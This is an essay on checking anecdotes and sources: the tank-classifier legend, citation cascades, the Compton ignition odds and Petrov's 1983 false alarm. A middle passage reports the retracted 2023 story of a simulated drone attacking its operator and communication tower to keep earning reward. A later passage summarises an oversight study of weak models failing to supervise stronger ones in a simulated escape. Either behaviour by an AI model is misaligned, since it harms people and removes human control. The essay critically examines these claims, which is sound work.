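The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, which researchers and journalists use to find and count cases. It includes the tank story as Incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. The editors call the story "potentially apocryphal" in the description, but other fields on the page present it as an ordinary event. They list the United States government as the alleged developer and user of the system and as the party it harmed.

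The entry dates the incident to 20 September 2011, which is the date of a comment, quoted by Gwern, in which Thom Blake called the story "probably apocryphal". No version of the story takes place on that date. An automatic classifier also put the case under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", a category that fits poorly, since the program in the story mistook clouds for tanks.

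The three reports attached to the entry do not corroborate the story. One is Gwern's article arguing that the event never happened, another concerns a simulation of a long space flight, and the third is the editors' own list of doubtful incidents (AI Incident Database, 2022). In that list, the editors downgraded several entries to "issues", for example because nobody had been harmed, and named Incident 29 as one they might also downgrade because the story "may be apocryphal". In late November 2026 it was still classed as an incident, and the database's *United States Government* page counted it among those the government had suffered. Anyone who downloads the table and counts rows by category, without reading the warning in the description, will count a legend as an AI failure.

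### What ten sources are worth

A likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of evidence. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a certain kind of witness would report an event 80% of the time when it had happened and 20% of the time when it had not, a report from that witness has a ratio of 80/20, or 4. Independent reports combine by multiplication:

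odds afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

Ten independent sources with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. This would change the odds of a claim from 1,000 to 1 against to about 1,049 to 1 in favour.

Once a lecturer has read the original account, he is equally likely to repeat it whether or not the event took place. His repetition therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and nine such lecturers leave the original ratio of 4 unchanged. Even if each of them checked the account enough to give a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio would reach only about 9.4.

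| Evidence | Combined ratio | Odds, starting from 1,000 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent sources | 1,048,576 | about 1,049 to 1 in favour |
| One source and nine tellers who each checked a little | about 9.4 | about 106 to 1 against |
| One source and nine copies | 4 | 250 to 1 against |

The multiplication is valid only if the sources would not all be wrong for the same reason. Two laboratories that use the same faulty chemical are not independent, even if their staff have never met. Witnesses who discussed what they saw before being questioned are not independent either.

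A story's popularity is weak evidence that it is true, for the same reason. The tank story is short and funny, and Kaufman points out that it lets the listener feel superior to the experts of the day. If nine lecturers in ten would repeat such a story when it was true, and nearly as many when it was false, its fame has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio is slightly above 1 because some people check stories first and drop those they can't confirm. But according to Gwern, even writers who are sure that the tank story is a legend can't resist retelling it.

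Nobody has come forward to say they worked on the failed network, which Kaufman and Gwern both see as evidence against the story. The Army kept some of this work secret, so suppose, as a guess, that a real failure would have had a 30% chance of producing no such witness in half a century. If there was no failure, there could be no honest witness to it, so the lack of witnesses has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3. Multiplying this by the original 4 gives 1.2, which is hardly any evidence that the failure happened.

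### How citations create authority

In a citation cascade, a claim gains authority because authors cite one another rather than new evidence. Researchers can measure this in scientific journals, where authors have to give references.

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) is the most thorough study of a single case. It examines the claim that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis and injures those fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, gathered all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed index that made a statement about this claim, which were connected by 675 citations. He traced every chain of references among them and found 220,553 chains that supported the claim.

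These citations led back to very little evidence. Four influential papers reported supporting data, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers had results that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from separate laboratories, covered 35 patients in total, 28 of whom had no affected muscle fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to all ten. The other six were rarely cited, though no one had published a rebuttal of them.

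Review articles, which summarise other people's work, caused much of the problem. One review, which contained no data on the question, was part of 63% of all the citation chains. Some papers also misreported their sources' findings. Three cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found nothing in three of its five patients. Others presented a hypothesis as fact, citing the paper that had proposed it.

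Greenberg showed that specialists had far more confidence in the claim than one laboratory's results could justify, though he did not prove the claim false. He picked the case because of its importance to patients, so we cannot infer from it how common such cascades are. For a rough idea of how often researchers carelessly miscite earlier work, *Telephone Games*, an article on a much-miscited method in psychology, reports a check of 3,347 statements citing earlier psychological research. In 9.5% of them, the author had completely mischaracterised the findings.

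A cascade can also start from a true statement. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reporting that addiction had been rare among 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioids. In 2017 Leung, Juurlink and colleagues examined the letter's citations, with two reviewers separately judging how each one used it. They found 608 citations, most of which used the letter as evidence that patients who take opioids rarely become addicted, as Becker recounts in a *BMJ* editorial. According to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets*, a majority left out that these were hospital patients who took the drugs during brief stays. Without that detail, the letter seemed to apply to people who take opioids for months to treat chronic pain.

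Leung and colleagues believe that this helped to cause the opioid crisis in North America by reassuring doctors. Their count shows how authors used the letter, but not how many prescriptions resulted from it. Tracing 608 citations to a real and honest source is not enough to confirm an anecdote, because the source also has to support the claim it is cited for.

Corrections can also spread by repetition. Many people have heard that spinach got its reputation for iron from a misplaced decimal point, which made its iron content look ten times too high until German chemists corrected the error in the 1930s. Ole Bjørn Rekdal's *Academic Urban Legends*, the best-known study of such stories, starts from a sentence in a 1995 medical paper by K. Sune Larsson, which Lusk's *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* reproduces. Larsson's only reference for the decimal error was a 1981 article by Hamblin,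 which gave no source. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), following the references turns up no study from the 1930s and no decimal error, and the names of the German scientists change from version to version, much like the details of the tank story. People who repeated the correction thought they were being sceptical, but they had checked it no more carefully than their opponents had checked the original claim.

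Researchers can repeat an unsupported number just as widely. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover through 76 academic articles, which had been cited 4,125 times in total. The estimate came from a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and offered no evidence for it.

### The drone that killed its operator

Cascades like these take decades to build up in journals. In 2023, a story about AI went through the same process in about a week, and most of the steps have surviving dated records.

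Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May. The society then published *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater. In the passage that made the report famous, which Willison (2023) copied on 1 June, Hamilton described "one simulated test" of a drone whose task was to destroy anti-aircraft missiles, with a human having the final say on each attack. In his account, the drone's training had rewarded destroying missiles, so it treated a refusal as an obstacle and attacked the operator. According to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, Hamilton added that after further training not to kill the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

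News sites and social media users picked up the story within hours, in reports such as The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test*. The story had an official source, a named officer and a technical mechanism that AI researchers had warned about for years. But every report relied on the society's summary of one talk, so additional reports added no independent confirmation.

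Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek soon denied that the department had run any such simulation, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). In a notice the society added to its report on 2 June, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said, "We've never run that experiment", but that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

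The denial deserves some caution because the Air Force had an obvious interest in making it, and Hamilton's retraction is not independent of it because he was a serving officer. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, or find out who had devised the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). But Hamilton was the only source for the test, so no evidence for it remained when he withdrew his account. Similarly, little evidence remained for the pipeline explosion once Thomas Reed stopped vouching for it. Hamilton's view that a drone could behave this way is a prediction, and defending it requires real experiments on systems trained by reward.

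In this case the speaker issued the correction quickly and publicly. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023) notes that the society promptly reissued its post. That helps only people who return to the original page rather than relying on their memory of the headline.

Corrections can fail even among people who cite them. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three publications exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 (about three in four) affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and only 40 rejected it. All three publications criticised the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them, so the proportion may not hold for other myths. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an author who cites a debunking accepts it.

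### References to papers that do not exist

The discussion so far depends on the cited works existing. That is less certain now, because language models sometimes produce references to works that nobody wrote.

Two large studies from 2026 tried to measure how common fabricated citations are. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises one by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, which covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in biomedical papers and on three servers for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. It estimates that there were at least 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. The studies cover different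 archives and use different methods, so their totals don't contradict each other, but the gap shows that the size of the problem is still unsettled. Both found a sharp rise from about the middle of 2024.

In an interview published in Chinese as *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (Lin, 2026), Topaz described using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking all the references. A journal editor still found one that did not exist, which led Topaz to begin the study. Topaz also said that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted when the team checked, and that other authors still cite them. The timing fits the spread of language models, but Topaz noted that the study did not establish the cause and that businesses selling ready-made papers are probably also involved.

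Invented references are hard to spot because they consist mostly of real parts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, describes one that had the title and venue of a real paper but an entirely wrong list of authors, all prominent in the field. Yin likewise found that such references tend to credit scholars who are already well known. A convincing bibliography entry, even one with a famous name, no longer shows that the work exists, so anyone tracing an anecdote has to open the cited work and find the passage.

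AI research has the problem too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

Alarming figures about fake references need the same checks as any other claim. In *Testing Our Foundations*, software and other screening flagged 464 suspicious references, but the researchers could confirm only 30 as fabricated when they checked by hand. The error was larger in a study of 50 surveys of research on language models, whose first version put the share of "phantom" references at 17%. When the researchers went back to the source files, the rate fell to about 0.14%, as they report in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). Most of the supposed phantoms had come from the way their method extracted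 and sorted the citations.

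## Checking a number: the odds of igniting the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, did ask whether a bomb could set fire to the air. Several of them later described the episode, and a technical report on the question survives. The story's best-known detail, odds of about three in a million, has much weaker support.

### One figure becomes several

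The novelist Pearl Buck published the number in 1959 in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She was describing a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would not proceed if the calculated chances of the explosion vaporizing the earth "were more than approximately three in one million." "Calculation proved the figures slightly less," she added, and the project continued.

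In her account, Compton set a limit in advance, and the calculated result was just below it. Later writers often repeat only one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues give the limit, while Reaction's opinion piece *AI must be killed off before it kills us* gives only the result. The two need different evidence, because the limit is a judgement about how much risk is worth taking and the result is a claim about physics.

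The size of the number changed too. The journalist Horgan writes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Compton told Buck the odds were slightly less than one in three million. Buck's figure was three in a million, or one in 333,333, so Horgan's is nine times smaller. In May 2025, The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gave the smaller figure, and the Ukrainian site dev.ua passed it on as Compton's own calculation.

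The Guardian was reporting on *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students. The paper gives the estimate as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in a hundred thousand, which is ten times Buck's figure and differs from the Guardian's by a factor of 90. Writers copied these errors just as others copied the details of the tank story.

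| Version | Figure | Equivalent to | Presented as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck, 1959 | about three in a million | 1 in 333,333 | a limit, with a result slightly below it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | three in a million | 1 in 333,333 | a limit |
| Reaction | less than three in a million | 1 in 333,333 | a result |
| Horgan, The Guardian | slightly less than one in three million | 1 in 3,000,000 | a result |
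| Engels and colleagues | less than three in a hundred thousand | 1 in 33,333 | a result |

Hendrycks and colleagues copy Buck's figure correctly but call it a "6σ" threshold. The Greek letter sigma (σ) stands for the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. On a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, the chance Q of a value more than a given number of standard deviations above the average is:

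Q(4.5) ≈ 3.4 in a million

Q(6) ≈ 1 in a billion

Three in a million therefore corresponds to about 4.5 standard deviations. A true six-sigma threshold would be about 3,000 times stricter. The "6σ" label probably comes from Six Sigma, a quality-control method in manufacturing. Its usual figure of 3.4 defects per million assumes that the average can drift by 1.5 standard deviations, which leaves 4.5. Readers will get very different limits for AI depending on whether they take "6σ" literally or use the number beside it.

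### What Compton said

Compton had already told the story in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, in which Robert Oppenheimer visits him at a lake in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates it to the summer of 1942, which fits the other evidence better. The physicist Hans Bethe also remembered 1942, and according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a history of fusion research, the Berkeley meeting that preceded the visit took place in July 1942.

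The memoir's account of the decision contains no number. As quoted in CSER's *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*, Compton demanded assurance, telling Oppenheimer that "these bombs must never be made" without "a firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview really took place. Buck paraphrases the three-in-a-million figure, so it depends on her having understood and remembered Compton correctly.

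In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote.

In a 1991 interview with Horgan, though, Bethe blamed Compton instead. He said that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations, or the better ones that followed, and was still haunted by the idea when he spoke to an interviewer. If so, Buck may have reported Compton accurately, and Compton may have misunderstood the risk. Bethe knew the physics firsthand but could only guess what Compton had told Buck.

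Two later writers think Compton did give the figure. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that Compton could easily have disowned the statement and, as far as Kent knew, never did. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* adds that Compton lived until 1962 and was still lecturing in the last month of his life. But people often let a mistake in a Sunday supplement pass, so his silence is only weak evidence. Kent also found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure.

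Even if Buck quoted Compton perfectly, she was recording what he remembered, or believed, some fourteen years after the test. Hendrycks and colleagues place the episode after the defeat of Nazi Germany in May 1945. Yet Compton's memoir describes the conversation as a choice between the bomb and "the slavery of the Nazis", which makes sense only while Germany might still win. By 1945 General Leslie Groves ran the whole project and Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, so it is also unclear whether Compton could have stopped the test.

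### How the physicists tested the idea

Edward Teller, who later championed the hydrogen bomb, raised the danger at Berkeley. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. An atomic bomb might heat the nearby air enough to start fusion, and the energy released might heat the next layer of air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air loses it.

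Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They first calculated the gain. As Wiescher and Langanke explain, the most favourable outcome turns two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and a helium nucleus and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Konopinski and his colleagues assumed that every fusion would release that much. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei, in effect assuming that any two that touched would fuse.

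They then calculated the loss. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give it off as X-rays when nearby charges deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. For each temperature of the nuclei, the authors worked out how hot the electrons would become and how fast they would radiate. They called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

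safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

A fire needs a safety factor below 1. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures and shrinks as the air gets hotter, but under the paper's pessimistic assumptions it never falls below about 1.6. It reaches that minimum at around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, where the air would still lose about 16 units of energy for every 10 it gained.

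The true safety margin was larger than a factor of 1.6. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the report had assumed. The report also identified a further energy loss, because light passing through very hot electrons takes energy from them through a form of Compton scattering.

The bomb was also far too weak to create such temperatures. Bethe (1946), writing in the *Bulletin*, estimated that the air around a bomb would reach about a million degrees. According to the report, the reaction could sustain itself only if a ball of air 57 metres in radius reached the extreme temperature required. Heating just the nuclei in that much air would take roughly a million times the energy of the first test, and the report's authors thought that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available for this.

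The report's last lines, which the historian Alex Wellerstein highlights on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, are more cautious than its calculations. They allow for a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and call further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experiments.

None of this produces odds of three in a million. The method gives a ratio of two rates, which determines whether the fire sustains itself or dies out. To turn that ratio into a probability, the authors would have needed to estimate how likely their assumptions were to be wrong, and by how much. Instead, they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were uncertain. It would also be a strange coincidence if such a calculation gave a figure just below a limit Compton had picked beforehand.

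### What they knew before the test

The report is dated 14 August 1946, almost thirteen months after Trinity, the first atomic test, on 16 July 1945. Some popular accounts get this wrong. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), for example, puts the report about six months before the test. The mistake makes the physicists look better prepared than the surviving documents can prove. It also misleads anyone comparing the caveats AI companies publish before releasing a model with the report's cautious ending, which was written after the test.

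Physicists did make calculations before the Trinity test. Bethe told Horgan that he looked at the problem in 1942 and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", which convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski, who studied it in more detail at Los Alamos. Wellerstein has found references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller but has not seen the report. He expects that the reasoning before Trinity was similar to that of the 1946 report, but he is not certain that it was the same.

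Participants disagreed about how solid the earlier work had been. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the earlier conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein notes that Teller was trying to show how safe the hydrogen bomb would be, which gave him a motive to exaggerate the earlier doubts. Bethe denied that the argument involved any great extrapolation. He pointed out that laboratory experiments had always confirmed the relevant theory, and that stars contain the same elements at higher temperatures without exploding. He conceded that estimates of the temperatures inside stars depended partly on theory, so he treated the example of stars only as supporting evidence.

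Wiescher and Langanke take a middle position. In their account, Bethe's estimates showed that the Trinity bomb would not create the temperature or pressure needed for ignition, but nobody could rule it out without measured fusion rates.

Stories from the test site do not settle the matter. Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, a senior official on the project, saw the flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. His reaction shows that people at the test remembered the old fear, but not that they had thought such a fire likely. Bethe said his own worry that morning was whether a component he had helped design would work. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* uses the bet well, opening with Fermi's wager but immediately adding that Bethe had calculated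 such a fire to be almost certainly impossible.

### Impossible, but how sure could they be?

One reply to Bethe is that "impossible" describes the physical world, not what anyone knew in 1945. If the physics rules out ignition, then a million atomic bombs would not ignite the atmosphere even once. But before the test, a physicist still had to ask how likely the calculation was to contain a mistake.

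Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explored this problem in a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*, which one of them mentioned in a comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. When an argument puts the risk of disaster extremely low, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

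Suppose a sound argument would rule out ignition completely, so the first term is zero. If the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 3 in 1,000 chance of ignition, the total probability would be three in a million. In this sense, a small probability was meaningful in 1945, and Bethe was wrong to dismiss the idea of odds.

But this does not justify Compton's number. The inputs in the example are invented, and changing either tenfold would change the answer tenfold. Nobody has found a wartime document that estimates them. The physicists also had several reasons to think the test safe. The bomb could not heat enough air, hot air would lose energy too fast, and the stars had not exploded. A single mistake was unlikely to undermine all of these reasons.

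Later work leaves little doubt about the physics. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, answered Dudley on behalf of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which had simulated a 375-megaton blast, nearly 19,000 times as powerful as Trinity. Even with greatly exaggerated fusion rates, the reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the blast's energy. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. According to Wellerstein, they calculated that igniting an ocean would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times the ocean's actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. These results confirm that Bethe was right about the physics, but they don't show how much confidence was justified in 1945.

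### The story in arguments about AI

Engels and colleagues take the name "Compton constant" from the story and define it as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The definition doesn't depend on what Compton said, and they call the story "apocryphal". But in the next sentence they write that his estimate led him to support the Trinity test, and they use this to argue that better estimates for AI would matter for policy.

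The size of the constant matters even more if the danger recurs. The paper gives a formula for the control half-life, the time after which humans would have an even chance of having lost control, if the same risk p arose at regular intervals τ:

half-life = τ × log(½) ÷ log(1 − p)

With Buck's risk of three in a million, the half-life is about 231,000 intervals. With the paper's version of Compton's figure, it is about 23,000, and with a risk of 10%, it is between six and seven. A tenfold copying error therefore changes the half-life by a factor of about ten.

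Tegmark has urged AI companies to repeat the kind of safety calculation done before the Trinity test, and The Guardian reported that his calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. In the paper, weaker language models tried to supervise stronger ones in four simple games. At one fixed gap in ability, supervision failed an estimated 48% of the time in a debate game and about 91% of the time in a simulated escape, with the other two games in between. The authors acknowledge that the games are simplified and recommend more realistic tests.

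Los Alamos is an awkward model for this. The physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclei and compared two rates, whereas AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction and no comparable theory of intelligence. The precedent is more useful for demanding that companies write down the mechanism they fear and show that it fails even under pessimistic assumptions, which is the kind of argument that reassured Bethe.

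The story has also been used as an example of recklessness. In 2026 an OpenAI researcher brought it up when commenting on the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. This was probably the appeal, reported by Democracy Now!, in which more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI company employees asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" AI. The researcher feared that a race with China would lead to excessive risks, and said that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere but went ahead anyway.

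A reply on a discussion forum corrected this account, pointing out that the feared reaction involved nitrogen and that the scientists did not believe the bomb might well burn the atmosphere when they tested it. But the reply overstates the case by saying they had found the probability to be zero, since it relies mainly on the report from 1946. The researcher's worry about a race does not depend on this story, but it needs an example of people going ahead despite a danger they still took seriously.

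Hendrycks and colleagues want humanity to keep its tolerance for AI risk near Compton's figure, so their argument depends on the number itself. No document from the 1940s shows anyone applying such a threshold, and it would not be wise just because Compton mentioned it. AI Impacts calculates that a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive in 1945 amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Kent worked from accepted limits on radiation hazards and proposed a maximum extinction risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future lives count. Readers can examine how he reached these limits, even if they find them impossibly strict.

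The well-supported part of the story is that scientists inside a secret weapons program noticed a possible global catastrophe, took it to a superior and did calculations before the test. They also judged the risk with little outside scrutiny. In early 1946, before the American nuclear tests in the Pacific, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman complained about this in a letter to Bethe. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. Wellerstein suspects that this letter may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write their report.

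## Asking what would have happened otherwise: Stanislav Petrov in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that a warning of American missiles was false. Hardly anyone disputes this. The more famous claim, that he prevented a nuclear war by doing so, is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if he had reported something different. Sources can establish what Petrov did, but they don't record what would have followed a different report. Judging the claim requires working out what would still have had to happen after such a report before the Soviet Union launched a missile.

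### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Oko satellites, which watched American missile fields for the hot exhaust of a launch. The fullest account is in *The Dead Hand* (2009) by David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for it. As Korducki (2025) retells it in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, a siren went off shortly after midnight and the word "LAUNCH" lit up in red. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. More warnings followed, until the system had reported five missiles. Petrov called his commanders and reported a false alarm.

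He gave several reasons afterwards, including that his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack and that he knew the system had flaws. According to a case study by the British think tank Chatham House, he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer, and was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that 11 of the system's first 31 satellites blew up because they carried explosives that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground.

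This evidence is much better than the evidence for the pipeline explosion. Petrov was there, and General Yuri Votintsev, the superior who heard his report, was the first to make the incident public. Votintsev also said that Petrov had acted correctly. A semi-official Russian history mentions the alarm, although it gives the month as July.

The cause of the alarm is less certain than most retellings suggest. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out where the satellite Cosmos 1382 was at the time. A line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have led to the sun, so high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, with each new cloud looking like another launch. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, and they did not know whether there were any high clouds that day. One point in its favour is that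 the Soviet Union apparently began using an additional satellite the next year that saw the missile fields from a different angle. However, Chatham House writes that readings from other satellites matched the first warning, which is hard to explain by a reflection that depended on one satellite's position.

### What Petrov did with the warning

In many retellings, Petrov keeps the warning to himself. According to the Arms Control Association, he later said that he had refused to pass the alert to Moscow. *AI and the human factor* (2024), in the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, says he decided "not to raise the alarm", and the broadcaster i24NEWS writes that the warning "never reached" the senior command.

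An alert had probably reached the General Staff, which directed the Soviet armed forces, before Petrov picked up the telephone. The magazine that reprinted the article by Forden and colleagues as *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) added details from an interview Petrov gave Hoffman for the *Washington Post*. According to these details, the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff's headquarters. Forden and colleagues say only that this was possible, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him to ask for more information.

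If only Petrov had received the warning, his silence would be enough to explain why nobody acted on it. If the General Staff received it too, other officers also saw a report of five missiles and didn't start a war, although they had Petrov's opinion to help them.

Some retellings also exaggerate Petrov's authority. Jonathan Hunt, in a review of *The Dead Hand*, writes that Petrov had ten minutes "to determine whether to launch a counterattack", but that decision was not his. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. *The New Fire*, a book on AI policy, calls him a "senior commander" in an extract published in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*.

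It is doubtful that Petrov even disobeyed protocol. His centre's job was to check whether the satellites' warnings were genuine, and declaring one false was a possible result of that check, though Chatham House writes that he acted in spite of standard procedures. His superiors did reprimand him, by his own account, for failing to write up the incident in the log. An earlier Chatham House report argues that individuals have several times prevented the use of nuclear weapons, often in "disobedience of protocol", but Petrov is a weaker example of this than his reputation suggests.

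### Splitting the claim into links

A counterfactual is easier to judge as a chain of separate steps. RAND, an American research organisation, does something similar in a study of accidental nuclear war. It uses fault trees, which are diagrams that start with a disaster and work back to the events that could produce it. For "one man saved the world" to be true, a different decision by Petrov would have had to lead through all of these steps:

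1. Petrov confirms the alarm.
2. Each command above him accepts it.
3. Radar does not contradict it in time.
4. The leaders order a launch.
5. The missile crews carry out the order.

If any step would have failed, there would have been no war that night. Estimating the probability of each step is a separate problem, discussed later with other near misses.

The first step is easy to imagine. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He also believed his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack if they had been on duty. This is only his opinion, but nobody has given a strong reason to reject it.

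The second step involves at least the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Officers there were used to false alarms and had procedures for checking them. Chatham House thinks that earlier satellite failures had made both Petrov and the General Staff wary. But if Serpukhov-15 had confirmed the warning, the officers would have had one less reason to doubt it, because the people who knew the satellites best would have vouched for them.

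Retellings most often go wrong on radar. Several accounts list the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons. But according to Forden and colleagues, the satellites could give perhaps 30 minutes' warning of an attack, while the radars could give at most 15, because they could detect warheads only after these had risen above the horizon. In a real attack, the radar screens would have stayed empty for about the first 15 minutes. Petrov decided in less than five, so the empty screens could not yet show whether the attack was real.

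Radar readings would have provided evidence later, while the leaders still had some time to decide, but even these might not have settled the matter. The radar network did not cover the approaches from the north and north-west, as Podvig (2003) explains in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*. A massive attack would certainly have crossed some radar's field of view, but five missiles might have gone undetected.

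Writers on both sides generally take the fifth step for granted, and nobody suggests that a junior officer could have launched without an order. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviets, with their tradition of centralised control, refused to let commanders launch on their own authority. The main dispute is therefore about the fourth step, and about what the Soviet leaders would have done with a warning that everyone below them had accepted.

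### Podvig's case

Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, has written about Soviet early warning for three decades and helped Hoffman with some of the material for *The Dead Hand*. He does not dispute Petrov's account and says Petrov deserves praise for his decision. But he rejects the assumption that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed.

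The United States kept the option of launching on warning because its land-based missiles might not survive a first strike. The Soviet Union also had many vulnerable land-based missiles, and in the 1970s it built satellites and radars to detect an attack. Podvig thinks Soviet planners still expected to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. In his view, almost all Western observers wrongly concluded from the vulnerable missiles and the warning systems that launching on warning was one of the main Soviet plans, or even the main one.

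During the 1980s the Soviet Union also began to prepare for what Podvig calls launch under attack. No attacker can hit every target at the same moment, so missiles that survived the first explosions could be launched before more warheads arrived. Under either plan, the Soviet Union would not fire until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory.

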